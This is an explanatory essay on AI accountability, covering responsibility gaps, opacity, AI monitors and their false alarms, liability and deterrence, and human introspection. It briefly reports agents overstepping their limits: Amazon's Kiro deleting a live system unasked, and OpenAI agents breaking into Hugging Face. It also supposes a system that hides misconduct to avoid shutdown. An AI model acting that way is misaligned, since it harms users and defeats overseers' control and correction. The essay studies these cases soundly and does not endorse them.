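# Whether AI systems can be monitored and held to account the way people are

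## The argument that responsibility rests with people who can be monitored

AI accountability is the idea that organisations should build and use artificial intelligence so that some identifiable party answers for bad outcomes. Carnegie Council's *AI accountability*, an introductory guide from an ethics institute, gives roughly this definition and lists what makes it hard to put into practice: the systems are complex and opaque, many parties contribute to each product, and some products can keep changing as they learn. AI agents have made this harder because they send emails, alter records and make payments, whereas earlier systems only produced text for a person to act on. One common response is to hold people responsible instead of the machine, since people build and use these systems, and employers, courts and regulators already know how to monitor and punish people.

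An early version of this argument appears on a page, supposedly from IBM training material of 1979, that reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that someone found the page among their father's work papers, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archives could not locate another copy. The maxim still circulates widely. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, argues bluntly that nobody can fire an AI agent or make it explain itself to a regulator, and that if a deployed system did something, a human created the conditions for it.

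US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy put this idea into a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on October 1, 2026. Some weeks earlier, the public had learned that agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes liability for people and companies, despite its headline. Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

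Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harmful outcomes of AI systems trace back to human decisions: to build a system, to deploy it, to give it access, to instruct it.
2. Others can identify the people who made those decisions, watch them, question them and punish them.
3. Monitoring and responsibility should therefore aim at people.

Besides its two premises, the argument assumes that people who expect to answer for an outcome can do something about it. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*, an opinion column for security professionals, makes this assumption openly when it argues that executives adjust quickly once the consequences affect their balance sheet or they lose their jobs. The assumption looks safe in the column's example of a company that connects an agent to its production systems with broad permissions and no oversight, because somebody made a careless choice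 and could have made a better one.

### Between the instruction and the outcome

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Warner's office of a bill on competition among such products, adds that an agent makes decisions "with minimal human oversight". *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that a chatbot replies and then waits for the user to write again, while an agent works out for itself the steps a goal requires and performs them, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The organisation that builds the underlying model is the developer, and the one that puts it to use, often a different company, is the deployer.

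Suppose a fraudster posing as a business customer asks a bank to send £48,000 to a supplier's "new" account. A manager has told a clerk to clear the day's payment requests. The clerk opens the customer's file, recognises the supplier's name, accepts the new account number and approves the payment. At another branch, the manager has given the same instruction to an AI agent. The agent reads the message, searches the customer's record, finds the supplier among earlier payees, changes the account number and releases the money.

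With older software the first premise would hold easily. As Trent points out, programmers used to supply both the goal and the method. If a conventional program had accepted the new account number, an investigator could have opened the code, found the rule that allowed it and identified who wrote it. People give an agent the goal but often leave the method open. The manager did the same with the clerk, whom nobody told to trust a familiar name. But the clerk is a person, so the search for a human decision about this particular payment ends with the clerk. If an agent takes the clerk's place, the human decision nearest to the harm disappears. The next nearest is the manager's decision to hand payment requests to an agent at all, which the manager may have made months earlier without thinking about changed account numbers.

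So the problem lies with the first premise. It holds as a claim about causes, since someone always built and deployed the system, but that person may not have decided on the harmful step or been in a position to foresee it. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with this by attaching liability to the earlier decision to build and deploy the system, and making it depend on what the developer knew or had reason to know. That works where the danger was foreseeable and a precaution was available. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a legal paper on how to tell one agent from another, argues that in the remaining cases, where a human could not practicably have prevented the harm, holding that human liable deters nothing. Philosophers call the extreme case, in which an AI system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame, a responsibility gap. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the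 case of agents that never had an identifiable owner.

### Monitoring, logs, audits and accountability

Monitoring is observing what a person or system does, while it happens or soon after, so that someone can step in. A bank monitors a £48,000 payment if a supervisor sees it in a queue and can still stop it. A log is a stored record of events, such as instructions received, tools used and results returned. It lets the bank find out a month later which account number changed and when. An audit is a later examination of records, systems or conduct against a stated standard, by someone other than those under examination. An outside examiner audits the bank by comparing a sample of account number changes with the bank's own rule on verifying them.

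*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, since open records do not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise them. A bank could therefore keep a complete log of its AI agent's actions without anyone being obliged to answer for them.

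Bovens wrote about officials and institutions, and he assumed that one can tell who acted and what they did. With AI agents, neither is certain. Adding those two conditions and his remark that accountability also serves prevention to his list gives five functions that monitoring performs when it works well on people: identifying who acted, observing the act, obtaining reasons, deterring misconduct and imposing consequences.

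### The clerk and the agent under supervision

The clerk can be identified quickly because the approval carries a login that belongs to one employee. The agent's approval also carries a credential, but it involves the manager who gave the instruction, the bank that deployed the agent and the developer that built the model. *Agents of Chaos (2026)*, a study of agents that dealt with several people at once, asks whether the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the deploying organisation should be held responsible, and finds responsibility under current designs "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". Contracts may assign responsibility in a way the bank did not expect. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Responsibility can also be hard to trace when an agent delegates. In Harvard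 Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of the Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads a task over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

The agent's actions are in some ways easier to observe than the clerk's. A supervisor can see what the clerk typed and perhaps hear a recorded call, but no record shows whether the clerk glanced at the sender's address. The agent's run can leave a transcript of its actions and, if the deployer keeps it, its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A supervisor might find in the transcript every search the agent made and exactly when it changed the account number.

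People may not have time to check what an AI agent does before it acts. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* observes that an agent can act on an invoice before anyone can examine its reasoning. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agent activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. He also said that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Practitioners at large companies, quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), say that regulators want deployers to take responsibility, but that deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and decision.

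The supervisor can also ask for reasons. The clerk might reply that the message looked like all the customer's earlier ones. The supervisor can check that against the file and ask further questions, which the clerk's job requires him to answer, although people are often mistaken about why they did something. The agent will also answer, probably more fluently, but the model generates its answer from the text of the transcript, and that answer may not describe the calculation that released the money. The chain of thought is better evidence in one respect, because the model produced it before the act. It still may not give the real grounds for the act, but researchers can test whether it does.

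Deterrence works on the clerk because he thinks ahead. He knows that auditors sample payments and that he could lose his job over a careless approval, so on most days he telephones the customer before he accepts a new account number. An agent has no job to lose. The bank can instruct it to telephone first, and this may well work, but then the bank is specifying the method again. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which Ruppert wrote for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, similarly says that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. Deterrence can still work on the bank. If the bank must refund the £48,000, it has a reason to let the agent flag changes of account number but have a person approve them.

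The clerk may face a warning, dismissal or, if he was in league with the fraudster, prosecution. The supervisor can withdraw the agent's access, narrow its permissions or switch to another model. Any of these may protect the next customer. All copies of a model share its flaws, but a correction can also reach every copy, whereas dismissing a clerk does not correct his colleagues. None of these measures makes the agent accountable in Bovens's sense. Only a person or a company can repay the money or face a judge.

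### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity most directly threatens the function of obtaining reasons. A system is opaque when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why one led to the other. Chesterman's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* separates three sources of opacity, and they call for very different remedies.

The developer may be keeping the system secret to protect an investment from competitors. Chesterman's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that scored how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a sentence that had drawn on such a score because other factors supported the sentence, but it required that in future cases the scores come with a written warning that the software was proprietary and its accuracy limited. A court can order disclosure, so secrecy poses no new problem for the law. A lack of expertise poses no new problem either.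 The bank's supervisor may be unable to follow a system that several IT teams have patched over the years, but a specialist can follow it and explain it to a judge.

The third source is what Chesterman calls natural opacity, which neither disclosure nor expertise can fully overcome. The models behind today's agents are neural networks, which perform very long series of multiplications and additions using billions of stored numbers, or weights. An automatic training process has adjusted these weights. Suppose one unit in the network receives the values 0.8 and 0.3, multiplies them by its weights of 1.2 and −0.5, and adds the results to get 0.81, which it passes on to other units. Anyone who has the file can check that sum and, with a computer or enough patience, repeat all the others that led to the approval of the payment. But the 0.81 is unlabelled, and no single weight stands for "trusts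 familiar suppliers". If anything in the network does correspond to such a disposition, it is probably spread across many numbers that are also used in unrelated calculations. Nobody, including the developer, has a complete translation from the numbers to reasons. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain.

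One objection is that the clerk's brain is naturally opaque too, since no supervisor reads neurons. This seems right, so natural opacity alone cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk. Supervisors can manage clerks without reading their brains because they know roughly what clerks want and fear, what a clerk can be expected to notice, and how an evasive answer sounds. How far anything comparable exists for AI systems is an empirical question.

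Some decisions may not need reasons. Chesterman notes that medicine accepts treatments because of clinical trial results even where the mechanism is unclear. Similarly, a bank could accept an agent for routine payments because its overall error rate is low. Chesterman argues that legal decisions are different because they require an assessment of the individual case. A customer who has lost £48,000 will also want to know why the bank approved that particular payment, and the agent's overall error rate doesn't explain that.

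Opacity can also shield people from responsibility. In another of Chesterman's cases, Volkswagen wrote code that recognised and gamed regulators' emissions tests. The argument for holding humans responsible clearly holds there, because people made the decision and used the software to hide it.

### Detection and false alarms

People cannot read everything that agents do, so they leave much of the reading to monitors. A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspect ones. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict the behaviour of interest from what it is allowed to read. They measure a monitor's performance by its detection rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags.

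Suppose the bank's agents approve 10,000 payments a day, of which 10 are fraudulent, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 frauds and about 100 of the 9,990 honest payments, so only about one alert in twelve is a real fraud. If the bank set the monitor to flag more readily, and this raised the detection rate to 100% and the false alarm rate to 5%, staff would face about 510 alerts a day to find the tenth fraud. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and some idea of how rare the bad cases are.

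Outside an experiment, the miss rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Researchers know how many bad cases an experiment contains because they planted them. The bank can count its false alarms by checking every alert, but it learns of a fraud that the monitor missed only if somebody complains.

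## Philosophical and economic arguments about who should answer for an AI system

If a customer complains about a missed fraud, the bank can check its log and see that its AI agent approved the payment, but the log does not show who should answer for the loss. Philosophers were debating that question long before AI agents could move money, and economists have separately studied how large a penalty must be to change behaviour.

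### The responsibility gap

The philosophical debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from two conditions that people ordinarily place on responsibility. The person must have known the relevant facts and must have had control, meaning the freedom to choose among suitable alternatives. These conditions are easy to apply to ordinary products. An owner who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion or can control it.

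Matthias then considers machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. In his example, a lift system in an office tower learns by trial and error where to send its cars, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The owner gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method and built it correctly, but the settings that caused the delay came from traffic in the building after installation. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their optimum, but Matthias doesn't think such a statistic helps to decide who is responsible for a particular failure. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

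Part of this argument does not fit today's agents well. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so unlike the lift, the bank's agent does not rewrite its own program as it works. But its behaviour depends on the text it reads on the job, including a fraudster's message, and no developer can test every such text in advance. The knowledge condition is therefore still hard to meet.

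In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers an aircraft run by an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case blaming them would be unfair. They also become less responsible as the system learns from its own experience, much as parents do once their children leave home. The commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he ordered the guns to fire, but it seems unfair to blame him for targets that the machine chose. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because he cannot see how anyone could punish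 it. Since he believes that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Leaving a human in charge of every decision to fire would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep doing this. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link between the weapon and its operator, and the side that does without the operator gains an advantage.

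Much depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow concedes that a merely unpredictable weapon may be enough like artillery for the commander to remain responsible. He finds a responsibility gap only where the machine makes its own decisions in some stronger sense, and he leaves open whether any machine does. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictability. Someone who doubts that the bank's agent has ends of its own can therefore set Sparrow's argument aside but still has to answer Matthias's.

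### Answering for the choice to deploy

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI ethics and law, challenges the control condition. Someone who has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash, but most people would hold the driver responsible because the driver knowingly took the risk. According to the chapter, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. The owner cannot predict when the car will hit someone, but knows, or ought to know, that such cars can hit cyclists.

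Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to bear responsibility, and concludes that nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. The chapter uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, since most of us would probably hold the officer who armed the child responsible. That seems right, but arming a child is wrong whatever happens next, whereas letting an agent handle payments is not. The example of the epileptic driver raises a similar doubt. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and had a doctor's permission to drive, far fewer people would blame him. The choice to deploy a system seems to justify blame only to the extent that it was a bad choice on the evidence available, so the chapter's argument doesn't cover deployers who were careful.

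The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility can remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. How often that happens depends on how broadly the harm is described. Any bank manager could foresee that an agent might pay the wrong person, but hardly any would have foreseen that it would accept a new account number because it found the supplier's name among earlier payees. If the broad description is enough, deployers answer for nearly everything and the gap almost vanishes, but it is wide if the law or morality requires the narrow one. A sensible test might be whether the description was specific enough to suggest a precaution. "It may pay the wrong person" would pass, since it suggests telephoning the customer before any change of account.

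Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, puts the burden more firmly on the deployer. Whoever deploys a system has judged it adequate for some purpose, and others can demand the reasons for that judgement without understanding how the system works. If the technology was inadequate, Kroll calls its use malpractice. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but they still face punishment when they fall below a standard of care. Kroll also claims that people can always examine and explain how a system works. This is hard to reconcile with what Chesterman calls natural opacity, but the charge of malpractice doesn't depend on that claim.

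After the US health insurer UnitedHealth began using a system called nH Predict, patients lost cover for nursing and rehabilitation. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and the workings of its internal AI review board. Those documents concern what people decided and knew, which is the evidence a charge of malpractice needs.

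### Too many people to ask

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is an exaggeration. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates one. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He reaches this conclusion by distinguishing being answerable from being to blame. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged off the death as bad luck. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

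Applied to AI, the condition covers many people. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Either choice alone would have been harmless, but together they cause a crash. Under this condition, Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole accident, because neither is excused by the other's contribution. So are any testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed.

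This would give the bank's customer plenty of people to question. But Kiener allows that a faultless person's answer may be just "I did my best, but I failed", and that people who prove they took due care avoid blame. Accountability in Bovens's sense includes the possibility of consequences, and here there may be none. Kiener has shown that somebody owes the customer an explanation, which is worth having, but there is still a shortage of people to blame when everyone took due care.

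*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome, because certain choices are tragic whoever makes them. That argument may have some appeal for a hospital that can treat only one of two patients, but a misdirected payment is not that kind of dilemma.

### Organisations, and the person nearest the machine

Individual blame can also fall short of the harm done where no AI is involved. On March 6, 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in Belgium, and almost 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* recounts that a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had left out lights that would have helped. Each failing looks small beside the result. An inquiry found that the operating company had very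 bad safety standards, and it is natural to think the company should answer for the blame that the individuals' shares do not cover. A company can adopt a rule, explain it to a court and pay damages.

List, a philosopher who works on group agency, compares AI systems to companies. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or if an arrangement is in place to transfer liability. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous. It adds that transferring liability can fill a gap only if there are already good grounds for holding groups responsible, in which case AI needs no special rule. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue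 that corporate responsibility is the wrong model for AI agents. Companies differ from AI systems in having directors who can read a judgment and change company policy.

The same idea has military versions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility through the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This arrangement would settle who resigns or pays, but it probably could not settle who is to blame, since a volunteer who offers to serve a stranger's prison sentence does not become guilty of the crime.

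In practice, responsibility often falls on the most junior person present. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had little control over it. *This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper column on Elish's work, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots and to the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car. The human may take the blame "accidentally or intentionally", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

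Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see a crumple zone in an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Kiro, the company's coding agent, was assigned to fix a defect in one service. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because the engineer's permissions had been broader than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent, and that Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule for human engineers to agents. Amazon's explanation is partly right, since over-broad permissions are a human mistake. But the missing approval rule was also a mistake, and no single engineer could have corrected it.

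A human reviewer can easily end up in the same position. The monitor with a 5% false alarm rate sent the bank about 510 alerts a day. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have about 56 seconds for each, and if she let the tenth fraud through, the log would show her approval. Medsker and Virmani say that companies often use such review steps to shield themselves from liability. In their view, a reviewer has real control only if she can see why the agent proposes an action, has time to think, and has the technical means to stop it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* similarly advises against uses of AI that reduce people to checking its outputs. It argues that weak oversight and accountability can make overall results worse even where the AI system is more accurate than what it replaced.

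### Blame and compensation

The customer who lost £48,000 may not much mind whose fault it was, as long as someone repays the money. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, separates the question of who is to blame for a harm from who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information, and that answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

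Blaming the manager for the payment requires evidence of what she knew or should have known about the agent's weaknesses, and what she could have done about them. Emails, test results and permission settings would help. The model's internal workings matter mainly if somebody could have inspected them beforehand and found the fault. To get compensation, the customer has to show the size of the loss and the agent's part in it, and the court has to determine who bears such losses under the contract or the law. Strict liability, which makes a party pay regardless of fault, requires nothing more. Under negligence law, the customer must also show carelessness, which requires evidence more like that needed for blame.

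According to Medsker and Virmani, Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt incorrect guidance about bereavement fares, and the airline then refused to honour it. When Moffatt sought compensation, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it was not responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline liable for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812. Air Canada's argument blamed the computer, which is one of four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts. The others are the number of people involved, the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault, and ownership without liability.

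To hold Air Canada liable, the tribunal needed to know what the chatbot told Moffatt, that he relied on it and how much he lost by doing so, but not why the answer was wrong. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually simple, with an identifiable victim, a single line of causation and a competent tribunal to hear the claim. A job applicant whom a faulty system has screened out may never learn that she has a claim. Air Canada's fare guidance was also plainly wrong in itself. Opacity matters more when an output is not, because the victim may then need to know how the system reached it.

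### How large a penalty has to be

An award of C$812 does not give an airline much reason to improve its chatbot. The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated offending as a calculation. Someone who expects to gain G from an offence, and to pay a penalty F with probability p, is deterred only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

pF > G

Suppose a clerk stands to gain £10,000 by helping a fraudster, and audits catch 5% of such cases. To deter the clerk, the penalty must exceed £10,000 / 0.05, or £200,000. If the bank audits more payments and catches 25%, anything above £40,000 is enough. More detection can therefore make up for a lower penalty, and a higher penalty for less detection. Rare audits with very large fines would be cheaper, since audits cost money and raising a fine costs little, but few clerks have £200,000, and a huge penalty does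 great damage when it falls on an innocent person. The calculation also assumes that offenders know their chance of being caught and weigh risks coolly, which many do not.

A developer rarely wants its product to cause harm, but it saves money by leaving out a precaution. Suppose a flaw in a model will cause £1 million of harm, and that victims can trace 40% of such harms to the developer. The developer's expected liability is then £400,000. If a precaution costs £600,000, a developer that looks only at its own costs will leave it out, although it would prevent £1 million of harm. To make the developer bear the whole expected cost, a court has to multiply damages by 1/p, where p is the probability that the harm is traced to the developer. Here that is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The developer then pays £2.5 million for each harm traced to it, so its expected liability is £1 million and the precaution is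 worth buying.

The victim in the traced case has lost £1 million, so the extra £1.5 million does not compensate that victim for any loss. The victims in the other 60% of cases get nothing unless the law directs the surplus to them. The sum needed for deterrence can therefore differ from the sum needed for compensation, just as blame and compensation require different evidence.

The multiplier is also hard to set. To know that 40% of harms are traceable, a court has to know how many were never traced, which is the same difficulty as with the bank's missed frauds. The developer can also lower the traceable share by keeping poorer records. If it falls to 20% while the court still multiplies by 2.5, expected liability drops to £500,000, and the developer can skip the precaution again. This is an argument for making record-keeping a legal duty, or for presuming fault where records are missing.

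The multiplier works only if the defendant can pay the higher damages. If the developer owns only £1 million, it will pay at most £1 million in 40% of cases, so its expected liability falls back to £400,000, the same as without the multiplier. Legislators can require insurance or minimum capital, or they can place liability on a richer party such as the deployer. Insurance ensures that the victim is paid, but it preserves the developer's incentive to be careful only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge the careless ones more.

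### Which evidence should count

Another economist, Bengt Holmström, worked out in 1979 which evidence a reward or penalty should depend on when an employer sees results but not effort. His informativeness principle holds that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about effort to what the result already provides, and should ignore signals that add none. A signal adds none if, given the result, it is equally likely whatever effort the person made.

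An invented example shows how much a court can learn about a developer from such a signal without examining the inside of the model. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that in a given year the systems of 1% of careful developers and 3% of careless ones cause a serious harm. If a court knows only that a harm occurred, the chance that the developer was careless is 75%. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers, but only 30% of careless ones, can produce a record of tests made before release. If a harm occurs and there is no such record, the chance of carelessness rises to about 95%. If there is a record, it falls to 50%, the same as before the harm.

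On this view, an AI system's opacity hinders a court in judging the developer only where looking inside the system would add to what the court knows about the developer's care. Holmström's result assumes that the signal, here a test record, is genuine. Once developers know that a test record lowers their penalty, careless ones will produce records too, and the signal will lose its value unless an auditor checks that the tests took place.

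The same reasoning counts against moral crumple zones. If reviewers have 56 seconds for each alert and no explanation of it, a careful one might miss 88% of the frauds and a careless one 90%. A missed fraud is then almost no evidence of how careful a reviewer was, and penalizing her for it can do little to improve her work.

### Sanctions on the AI system itself

Becker's F, the punishment, has to be something that the offender would rather avoid and takes into account beforehand. For a machine, Sparrow considers options such as docking its wages, confining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He thinks none of these would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer, and suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry about military robots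 the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if the reactions of others cannot affect it, and that they cannot affect today's systems, but it does not rule out that this will change. If a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to insist that the result could feel no pain. But Sparrow observes that an army whose machines could suffer would have to worry about their deaths as it does about those of its soldiers.

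Whether a system can suffer may be the wrong test if the aim is deterrence. Becker's calculation requires only that the threat of a consequence change behaviour, whether or not the system feels anything. A system that acted to avoid being shut down might respond to a threat of shutdown, and experiments can test whether a given model does. Such a system would also have a reason to hide what it had done, as people do, so the threat's effect would depend on how well monitoring could detect misconduct.

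Developers can usually correct a model more directly by retraining it on cases like the one that went wrong, which adjusts its weights whether or not the model anticipates consequences. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that technical repair may replace punishment if the aim is to prevent a repetition, but acknowledges that a system can have so many layers that its designer fails to find the fault. Even a repair that seems to work needs testing, since an agent that has learned to question changed account numbers may still be fooled by a changed telephone number.

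Withdrawal is more certain than retraining, but also more costly. The bank loses an agent that handled thousands of payments correctly, and the replacement may have the same weakness. If a regulator orders the withdrawal, the developer loses revenue, which can serve as the F in Becker's formula, so a sanction on the system deters the company behind it. Neither withdrawal nor retraining repays the customer.

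The law could let a machine hold money from which to compensate people it harms. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines, meant to avoid disputes about whether they have minds. If the bank's agent had a fund of £100,000 in its own name, the customer could recover the £48,000 from it without proving anyone's fault. But the money would come from whoever had filled the fund, and any incentive to take care would be theirs. Losses above £100,000 would not add to that incentive, so beyond that sum the owner would be in the same position as the developer who cannot pay, except that the law would have deliberately limited the owner's liability.

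## Studies of people: how well they explain themselves and respond to being watched

The argument for aiming monitoring at people assumes that monitoring works well on them. It assumes, for example, that the clerk who approved the £48,000 payment can tell his supervisor why he did it, and that he will take more care if he knows somebody will check. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions, mostly without AI in mind, and neither is as reliable as the argument requires.

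### Asking people for their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

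Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation rely on a general theory of what affects such choices, not on a memory of how they chose. On this view, shoppers mention knit and sheerness because these are sensible reasons to prefer a stocking. If it is right, a stranger who shares the theory but never made the choice should explain it equally well.

Nisbett tested that prediction with a colleague, Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Because different readers had different files, the researchers could calculate the true effects and compare them with the reports. The correlation between the two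 (1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none) was 0.94 for ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but −0.31 for how much the readers liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought her, and 0.11 for how flexible. Outsiders who had never seen a file guessed how such details would affect them, and their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports on every rating. The readers seem to have known little about their own judgments beyond common knowledge, such as that good credentials make a person seem intelligent.

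The clerk's explanation that the fraudulent message looked like all the customer's earlier ones may be of this kind, since anyone guessing at a clerk's reasons would suggest it.

These studies have weaknesses. Critics have disputed some of the statistics, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study misses the proper target of introspection because it asks about the psychological causes of the deciding process rather than the process itself. That distinction may matter for a theory of the mind, but it helps little for the bank's supervisor, who wants to know the causes.

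Newer evidence suggests that people can explain their choices better than earlier studies implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the 100 choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the figure for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

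Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider could. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants knew something that outsiders could not infer. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own introspection did not predict it, so a person's confidence in their stated reasons may not show how reliable those reasons are.

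The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. In the newer studies, participants could see the nine attributes on the screen, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People seem to know a good deal about considerations they weigh deliberately, and much less about influences they would never count as reasons. The clerk can probably say whether he pays more attention to the supplier's name or to the size of the payment, but he probably wouldn't know if he approved requests more readily at the end of a long queue.

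### Defending a choice one never made

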